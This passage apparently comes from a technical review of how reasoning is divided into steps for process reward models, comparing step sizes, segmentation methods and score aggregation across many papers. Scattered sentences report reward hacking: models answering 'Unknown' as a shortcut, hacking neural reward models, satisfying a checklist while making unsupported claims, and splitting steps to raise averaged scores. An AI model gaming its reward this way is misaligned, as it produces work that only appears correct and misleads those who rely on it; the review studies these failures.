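Step rewards ought to help with problems like these. The researchers sampled five solutions to each problem, and if all five were wrong, GRPO gave each an advantage of zero and the model learned nothing. Suppose each wrong solution has a reward of −1, and two of the five earn an extra 0.2 for getting the first price right. The mean is −0.92 and the standard deviation about 0.1, so those two get an advantage of about +1.2 and the other three about −0.8, and the model would have something to learn from even though all five answers are wrong.

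None of the step rewards worked, whether the researchers marked steps with tags or split the text at sentence ends or line breaks. Varying which tokens received the rewards did not help either.

The task itself was learnable, as the results on the price problems show.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-3B, % right | Qwen3-0.6B, % right | Qwen3-1.7B, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
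| GRPO on easier problems first | 94.1 | 50.0 | 97.1 |
| GRPO with a correct solution added to every group | 65.7 | 60.6 | 99.3 |

With outcome rewards alone, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half of the problems and takes no calculation. That shortcut may also be why the step rewards failed, since a model that relies on it gains little from working through the prices.

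This evidence counts more against step rewards than against any particular way of dividing reasoning into steps, because the rewards also failed when tags marked the steps exactly. The evidence is also limited, since the researchers describe these attempts in a short appendix without figures, the models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the problems were synthetic.

### Cuts that break a valid step

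*A Survey of Process Reward Models* makes the most direct criticism of segmentation itself. It warns that line breaks and other fixed markers impose an artificial structure on the reasoning, and that the resulting awkward cuts can make a PRM penalise a valid partial step.

The problem is clear in code because its parts are nested. A cut after the line "if the list is empty:" leaves a piece that ends with a condition and no action. The piece isn't wrong, but a PRM trained on complete statements may give it a low score. Scoring whole functions avoids this, but one score may then cover forty lines, and the PRM loses most of its advantage over an ORM. The survey concludes that the field has no principled way to tell where a thought begins and ends.

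The survey doesn't measure how much harm awkward cuts do. Cutting at random positions did little harm when AdaptiveStep's PRMs ranked finished solutions, but accuracy collapsed when PRPO trained a model with random cuts. Awkward cuts therefore probably matter most in reinforcement learning.

The survey suggests several remedies but reports no tests of them. A model could learn special tokens that mark its own step boundaries, which is close to what StepWiser does. A PRM could score the same text at several scales, with small rewards for correct syntax in a line and larger ones for the logic of a block. Or a separate critic could continuously monitor the model's internal states and intervene only when the reasoning goes off course, without dividing the reasoning into steps.

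### Scores that describe the whole prefix

The reply that works for single tokens also answers the first objection: a step needn't be meaningful if its score describes all the text so far. Let Vₖ be the chance of reaching the right answer from the k-th boundary, and let

reward for piece k = Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁.

The rewards then add up to the last value minus the first, wherever the boundaries are. Suppose that in the 20! solution this chance is 0.6 at the start, still 0.6 after line 2, 0.1 after line 3 and 0 at the end. With a cut at every line, line 3 gets −0.5. With blocks of three lines, the first block gets −0.5, so two harmless opening lines share the penalty. The total is −0.6 both times. A poor cut can spread the penalty to harmless lines but doesn't change its size, and a model gains nothing by splitting its text more finely. With PRMs whose step scores are summed or averaged, it can.

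This is a good answer to the problem of defining a step, but V is hard to estimate. With eight rollouts at each of only ten boundaries per trace, DeepSeek-R1-Zero would have had to generate about 40 times as much text in training as it did. A trained PRM can estimate V with far less computation, but it is the kind of neural reward model that DeepSeek found models could hack.

### A judge that reads the whole trace

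A language model judge can also read a finished trace, quote the faulty passage and explain the error. Nobody has to divide the trace into steps beforehand, because the judge marks only the errors. In the 20! solution, it could quote 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ without the true equality on the same line. It wouldn't have to decide whether "Wait, check that" is a step, and it could see whether the solving model later corrected the mistake.

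Judges that read whole solutions lead on benchmarks for finding errors, though not on all of them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* collects results for PRMBench in which o1-mini scores 68.8 and the best PRM, with 7 billion parameters, scores 68.9. The benchmarks also require judges to answer in terms of steps or sections marked in advance, so they don't test how well a judge would choose a passage itself.

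Choosing which passage to quote brings back a smaller version of the boundary problem. One judge might quote only the false equality and another the whole line, so a benchmark would need a rule for how much overlap counts as agreement. In training, the length of the quotation would determine which tokens to penalise. The other two objections still apply in full, because the judge may be wrong and the model can learn to write text that the judge accepts.

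### When the model acts in turns

Reasoning is much easier to divide into steps for agents, which are models that use tools such as a search engine. An agent writes some reasoning, issues a command and waits for the result, so each turn has an exact beginning and end. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* describes PRMs that already score agents' actions in web navigation and other computer tasks.

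*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats each turn as a step when training models to answer medical questions. In each turn the model reasons and then either searches for evidence or gives its answer. A language-model judge scores the turn on a checklist that the researchers designed with clinicians around five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. The judge uses only the criteria that fit the turn. For example, it scores a search on acquiring evidence and the final answer on assessing the decision.

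Each turn is then compared with turns from other attempts at the same question that began in a similar situation. The training signal for turn k is

Aₖ = (outcome advantage of the whole attempt) + 0.05 × (process advantage of turn k).

Zhang and colleagues also trained models with a process reward for the whole attempt, to test the effect of dividing the reasoning into steps. The table gives average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3. Some models first learned from example solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

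| Reward | 1.7B, no examples | 1.7B, after examples | 4B, no examples | 4B, after examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 54.2 |
| Outcome only | 41.0 | 46.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| Outcome and whole-attempt process reward | 41.5 | 43.8 | 56.8 | 57.1 |
| Outcome and per-turn process reward | 47.8 | 47.1 | 61.2 | 59.5 |

Without examples, adding a reward for each turn to outcome-only training raised the smaller model's score by 6.8 points and the larger model's by 4.7. Adding one process reward for the whole attempt raised scores by almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues explain that with a single reward, an early search gets credit or blame for how well the model handled evidence several turns later. Any judge that reads a whole trace and returns only one score has this problem, though a judge that identifies the faulty passage may not.

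When all eight attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, the outcome advantage is zero and the process reward is the only signal. Much of the benefit may come from questions like these, which would explain why the gains look large for a signal with a weight of 0.05.

However, the advantage over outcome-only rewards shrank to 1.1 and 2.1 points after training on examples. Without that training, more than half of the 4-billion-parameter model's 4.7-point advantage came from one medical calculation benchmark, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. The paper also acknowledges that a model may learn to satisfy the checklist while still making unsupported claims.

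A turn with exact boundaries can still be a coarse unit. In one of the paper's hand-picked cases, a 12-year-old has leprosy with four numb patches of skin. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model describes the symptoms correctly and names the right drugs for the more extensive form of the disease, but that form starts at six patches. The mistake is in one clause, but the score applies to the whole turn. A reasoning model may also write thousands of tokens between two tool calls, and DeepSeek's first objection still applies within such a turn.

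### Gains in small models

Several papers since DeepSeek's, including P2T, have reported gains from step-level rewards. Their results are hard to compare with DeepSeek's because the scale is so different. FaithMed's training ran for 300 updates, each with eight attempts at 32 questions, or about 77,000 attempts in total. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 70 times as many solutions, which gives a model far more opportunity to find a weakness in a process reward model.

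Both findings could be right, because step rewards may help small models most and become less useful as the base model improves. A model learns little from outcome rewards if it almost never reaches the right answer. In early experiments with outcome rewards, DeepSeek found no meaningful improvement on the AIME with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and saw substantial gains only with models of at least 32 billion. It's unclear whether any large laboratory used step-level rewards to train its leading models in 2026.

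## How step size changes label cost, precision and accuracy

DeepSeek rewarded only the final answer, so it did not have to choose a step size. Researchers who did choose one seldom tested a second size while holding everything else fixed.

| Case | Unit | What sets the boundary | Source of labels | Typical steps per solution | Did anyone vary step size alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Line | The model, trained to write one step per line | People | About 12 | No |
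| Math-Shepherd | Line | Line breaks | Rollouts | Fewer than 20 | No |
| OmegaPRM | Any run of tokens | A binary search with a minimum length | Rollouts | Up to about 16 | No |
| Cobbe and colleagues' verifier | Token | Every token is a step | The final answer | One per token | Yes, against one score per solution |
| AdaptiveStep | About 40 tokens | Tokens the model was unsure of | Rollouts | About 5 | No |
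| StepWiser | Chunk with one purpose | The model, trained on a larger model's divisions | Rollouts | 6 to 7 | Partly, against blank-line pieces |
| Kim and Yun's provers | Tactic | Lean's grammar | Lean | Depends on the proof | No |
| ProcessBench | Paragraph | A language model | People | 5 to 9 | No |
| DeltaBench | Section | GPT-4 | People | 16 | No |
| SWAP | About 350 tokens | A token count and the next line break | The model's probability of the right answer | Up to 25 | Yes, but the strength of the step signal changed too |
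| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Whole solution | Tags around the reasoning | An answer checker | 1 | No |

Cobbe and colleagues ran the cleanest test in the table, comparing the two extremes of step size. Their token-level verifier beat the one that scored finished solutions, but dropout closed most of the gap. The best evidence on intermediate step sizes comes from other papers.

### Merging neighbouring steps

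Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, started from the observation that models often write several correct steps that repeat one another. A PRM learns little from the repeats. Their method, CFPRM, doesn't try to detect them and simply merges neighbours:

1. Choose a window size C and join every C consecutive steps into one.
2. Give the joined step the label of its last member.
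3. Reduce C and repeat, down to single steps.
4. Train the PRM on all of these, from the largest steps to the smallest.

At test time the PRM scores single steps as usual.

Their worked example has seven steps, of which the fourth and seventh are wrong. With C = 4, the first four steps become one wrong step. With C = 3, steps 4 to 6 become one step, which takes step 6's label and so counts as correct despite the mistake in step 4. Labelling a merged step by its last step follows Math-Shepherd's idea that a label describes whether the right answer can still be reached, and here the model had recovered from its mistake. This case was probably rare in their experiments, because they trained on PRM800K, where labelling usually stops at the first error.

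Hu and colleagues trained PRMs from a general and a mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B, using three training objectives. Cross-entropy and squared error push each step's score towards its label, while Q-ranking trains the PRM to rank the steps of a solution against one another. The table gives best-of-N accuracy with C = 2, averaged over N = 8, 16, 32 and 64. Each result is the mean of five runs. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems.

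| Model and objective | GSM-Plus, % right without / with merging | 500 MATH problems, % right without / with merging |
|---|---|---|
| General, cross-entropy | 67.6 / 68.7 | 75.4 / 76.4 |
| General, squared error | 68.4 / 69.7 | 71.7 / 75.1 |
| General, Q-ranking | 67.5 / 69.1 | 75.3 / 76.4 |
| Mathematical, cross-entropy | 69.4 / 71.2 | 82.0 / 82.6 |
| Mathematical, squared error | 69.1 / 70.4 | 81.8 / 82.6 |
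| Mathematical, Q-ranking | 71.3 / 71.8 | 84.1 / 85.0 |

The gains are small, ranging from 0.5 to 3.4 points with a median of 1.1, but fairly consistent. Accuracy fell in only three of the 48 comparisons behind these averages. Moving from one label per solution to one per step made a bigger difference on MATH, where the unmerged PRMs beat an ORM by 2.0 to 6.4 points.

For the mathematical model, they also tried C = 3 and C = 4. Merging still generally helped, but with Q-ranking and C = 4 the gain disappeared on GSM-Plus, and accuracy on MATH fell below the result without merging. They attribute the drop to the large window hiding relations between neighbouring steps, which Q-ranking depends on. They recommend a window of 2 or 3.

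The experiment gives less evidence about step size than it seems to, because CFPRM adds the merged steps to the original ones, which also gives the PRM more training data. The added data may not be new. In Hu and colleagues' formulas, the PRM's input for each step is the whole solution up to the end of that step. A merged step ends where its last member ends and has the same label, so it repeats an example already in the data, apart from any marker between the steps. For the first two objectives, C = 2 may do little more than count every second label twice. Training on extra copies of the unmerged data would show how much the merging itself contributes.

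*Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also adds merged pairs of steps to the training data and scores single steps at test time. It argues that merging smooths out label noise from ambiguous step boundaries. The same question about the control applies.

### Sentences, tokens and whole replies

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) compares a reward model that scores whole replies with one that scores every sentence and one that scores every token. All three predict which of two replies people prefer, a task without right answers. They started from Llama 3.1 8B and learned from the same 64,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. All the labels covered whole replies, so the experiment varied the size of the scored unit but not the size of the labelled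 unit.

A small segmentation model finds the sentences, because punctuation rules stumble over decimal points and code. If R is the model's score for the text so far, then

reward of sentence i = R(text up to the end of sentence i) − R(text up to the end of sentence i − 1).

The reward for a reply is a weighted sum of its sentence rewards, and the model learns the weights. If every sentence had the same weight w, the intermediate scores would cancel and leave w × (R(whole reply) − R(prompt)), which is just a reply-level reward model.

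On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs of replies, the sentence-level model outperformed the reply-level model by 2.7% on average. On reasoning questions, it beat both other models by more than 4%. The researchers then used the reward models to train a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the replies to 805 prompts. The table shows how often the model trained on sentence rewards won.

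| Opponent | Wins, % | Wins after adjusting for length, % |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on reply-level rewards | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Trained on token-level rewards | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| Trained on the same sentence scores, combined into one reward per reply | 55.8 | 53.4 |
| Trained on sentence rewards taken from the reply-level model | 76.5 | 59.5 |

Adjusting for length nearly eliminates the advantage over reply-level rewards. It increases the advantage over token-level rewards, which fits the researchers' observation that token-level training produced wordy replies.

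The third row is the best test of granularity, because the reward model and the sentences are the same and only the placement of the reward differs. Placing the reward at sentence ends helped modestly. In the fourth row, a model that has learned to score only finished replies scores unfinished ones.

The details of scoring mattered as much as the choice of sentences. A plainer version scored the text so far at each sentence end and averaged the results. It did worse than the reply-level model (40.1% against 44.0%), but without the special token that marks sentence ends, a model trained with the same plain scoring won 57.6% of comparisons with the reply-level one. The smallest segmenter did worst, and the largest beat the middle one by only 0.06% while adding 19.7% to the training time.

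These results only partly match those of S2T-RLHF, where sentence rewards made training steadier but the judges disagreed about whether sentence or token rewards gave better final replies.

### Functions and lines of code

Scoring a program line by line can produce hundreds of steps. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) instead treats each function as a step and prompts the model to write short, separate functions, starting with the main one. In its example, a program that finds the median of two sorted lists, the main function sets up a binary search, a second function fetches the values on either side of a cut, and a third checks whether the cut is correct.

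Each function was labelled with rollouts, and the noisy labels were then corrected with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works. To choose among eight programs, the PRM averages the scores of the functions in each one.

This PRM beat an ORM by 0.9 to 2.7 points on 454 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with four models writing the programs. It beat Skywork-PRM, which treats each line as a step, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. This is the closest thing to a comparison of line steps with function steps, but the two PRMs also differ in training and label correction.

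An ablation removed the prompt that asks for functions, which in effect turns the PRM into an ORM. On 131 recent problems, with OpenAI's o4-mini writing the programs, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 80.1%, a difference of one problem. Removing the label correction also resulted in one fewer problem solved. Removing the prompt affected the programs as well as the scoring, because the model writes different code without it.

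Using functions as steps also has a limitation when a program contains only one function, because the PRM then gives the program one score, as an ORM would. Zhang and colleagues found that harder problems tend to need more functions, but that o4-mini solved some hard ones with a single function.

### Two pieces, six pieces or ten

*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) runs a more direct test on models that write long reports, changing the number of segments while keeping the method the same. The model writes one segment at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each segment from 0 to 5 on whether it fits its section title, follows from the text before it and addresses the question, and the average score is the reward. GRPO then compares eight candidates for the same segment, all continuing the same text.

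They trained Qwen3-8B with five different numbers of segments. Both columns are scores out of 100 on benchmarks of long-form writing.

| Segments | DeepResearch Bench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.26 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 35.64 | 65.6 |
| 6 | 36.95 | 67.4 |
| 8 | 33.20 | 66.8 |
| 10 | 33.58 | 64.3 |

For comparison, training with one reward for the whole report scored 33.42 and 63.7. Xu and colleagues conclude that using two segments leaves the reward too sparse and that using ten makes the report less coherent.

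The rise and fall is plausible, but the peak at six is less certain than it looks in the table. The same method and model scored 35.61 and 70.6 in the main experiment, so scores vary as much between experiments as between neighbouring rows. The outlines in the training data also had three to six chapters. Eight or ten segments therefore don't match the chapters, which may lower the score for fitting the section title.

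Another experiment separates two benefits of smaller segments. When the judge scored each segment but GRPO applied the total to the whole report, the final score rose from 33.42 to 34.16. When GRPO applied each segment's score only to that segment, the final score rose to 35.61. About a third of the gain came from judging smaller segments and two thirds from applying each score only to its own segment.

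In mathematics, *StepMathAgent* (2025) used GPT-4o to divide solutions into about 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 steps before grading them. As the number of steps rose, the grades first moved closer to those of human markers and then further away. The paper attributes the later divergence to overly long steps and, in the next sentence, to overly fine division. Only the second explanation fits, since dividing a solution into more steps makes each one shorter.

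SWAP showed a similar pattern on long traces, where 350-token pieces balanced accuracy and length better than shorter or longer ones. But nobody has found a best size that carries over from one task to another, and six segments of a report aren't the same kind of unit as 350 tokens of a mathematical trace.

### What smaller steps cost

A simple model shows why an intermediate size might do best. Suppose a trace of L tokens has K steps of equal length. If each label costs c, then

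label cost = c × K

and a correct label on the first wrong step locates the error to within L/K tokens.

The cost formula fits labels from rollouts better than labels from people. A person has to read the whole trace however it is divided, so merging two lines into one step removes one rating but doesn't shorten the reading.

The table shows the trade-off for a 600-token trace with eight rollouts per boundary. The last column assumes a sound trace from which the model has a 50% chance of finishing correctly at every boundary. It gives the chance that the estimated success rate drops by 50 points or more between at least one pair of neighbouring boundaries by luck alone.

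| Steps (K) | Tokens per step | Rollouts | Chance of a false drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 32 | About 14% |
| 15 | 40 | 112 | About 42% |
| 60 | 10 | 472 | About 90% |

Each comparison between neighbouring estimates shows such a drop about 4% of the time. The last column is calculated as if the comparisons were independent, which isn't quite true because neighbouring comparisons share an estimate. As with hard labels, dividing the reasoning into finer steps makes a false alarm by chance more likely.

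Smaller steps may also contain less signal. With a success rate near 50% and J rollouts at each boundary, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.25 / J),

which is 0.25 for eight rollouts. Eight are therefore just enough to detect a drop of 50 points at two standard errors. If a single slip causes the whole drop, the step containing it shows all 50 points at any step size, and a finer division locates the slip better for a proportionate increase in cost.

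If the drop is spread evenly over the trace, each step shows only 0.5/K, and detecting that takes

J = 8K²

rollouts per boundary. That is 200 for five steps and 1,800 for fifteen, so the total number of rollouts grows roughly as K³. Real traces lie somewhere between these extremes. The false factorisation of 200,000 in the 20! solution is a sudden slip, while a poor plan may lower the chance of success gradually.

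Methods can reduce the compute needed for labeling without using larger steps. OmegaPRM's binary search checks only some of the step boundaries. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* uses rollouts only for the first step and scores the rest by how informative they are, which takes less compute. This combination gave the best overall results in the paper's ablation and was an estimated 3.4 to 5.2 times as efficient as the comparison. Using rollouts for more steps took more compute without improving the PRM.

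Step size also changes the ratio of positive to negative labels. If labelling stops at the first error, and that error is in line 10, labelling by line gives nine positive labels and one negative, while labelling in blocks of five lines gives one of each. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that existing PRMs accept too many wrong steps, and attributes this partly to training on unbalanced labels such as PRM800K's, most of which are positive. Smaller steps would make the imbalance worse unless training gave negative labels more weight.

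### How the number of steps changes a score

The number of steps also affects how a trained PRM ranks whole solutions from its step scores. Multiplying the scores favours solutions divided into fewer steps. *VersaPRM* lists three alternatives: the lowest step score, the average and the score of the last step. The table compares all four methods on three solutions. Two are sound, one with fifteen steps and the other with five. The third has four steps scored 0.95 and a doubtful middle step scored 0.60.

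| Way of combining scores | Fifteen steps at 0.95 | Five steps at 0.95 | Five steps, one at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Lowest score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the step scores ranks the short solution with the doubtful step above the long, sound one. Using the lowest score or the average ranks them correctly, but a model can raise its average by splitting sound steps into smaller ones, as happened in *ScalePRM*.

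OpenAI's results suggest that multiplying step scores together did little harm on PRM800K's one-line steps. Lightman and colleagues' PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the lowest step score, a difference of three problems out of 500. When they counted neutral steps as negative, the lowest score did slightly better, at 77.8% to 77.4%. They chose the product but noted that it creates "a slight bias against solutions with a larger number of steps".

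The difference may be small partly because the generator wrote lines of similar size, so a solution with more lines usually contained more reasoning. A longer argument has more places to go wrong, so a lower score can be justified. The penalty is an artefact when two solutions differ only in how they divide the same argument, which is more likely when several models write the solutions or when a model chooses its own step boundaries.

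The calculation also assumes that the PRM gives a step 0.95 whatever its size. If the PRM were consistent, a step made by merging three lines at 0.95 would score 0.95³, or 0.86. The scores of five such steps would multiply to 0.46, the same as for the fifteen separate lines, so how the solution is divided wouldn't affect its score.

Actual verifiers don't seem to behave this way. *CoLD* (2025) tested PRMs on pairs of steps with the same logical content but different lengths, and the longer versions consistently got higher scores. Under the product rule, solutions with longer steps would benefit twice, because they have fewer scores to multiply and each score is higher.

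A language model prompted to judge steps can have the opposite bias. *LUCID* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's judgements with the true labels. For steps of up to 200 characters, the share GPT-5-mini accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points below the share that were correct. For longer steps, the gap was about 30 points. Length may not explain the whole gap, because long steps tend to come late in a trace, where this judge was harsher anyway. AdaptiveStep's pieces are on average shorter than 200 characters (roughly 50 tokens), and DeltaBench's sections are several times longer, so the same judge could give noticeably different verdicts on the same trace depending on which method divided it.

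In reinforcement learning, K may change during training. *ExpRL* (2026) marks steps by the headings the model writes. Before training, a typical answer had several headings, but after training with step rewards and a clipped length penalty, many had one or none. The paper attributes the drop to the clipping, because the number of headings remained varied in a run without clipping. That run used a different version of the 4-billion-parameter model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

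*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* reduces the effect of K by scoring small steps but rewarding larger ones. In solutions with right answers, it joins consecutive steps with the same verdict into one "thought", which gets a single reward. Four correct steps in a row get the same reward as eight, so a model can't raise its reward by splitting correct reasoning into smaller steps. Merging also reduces the effect of individual scoring errors, though one false verdict in the middle of a correct passage still splits it into three thoughts.
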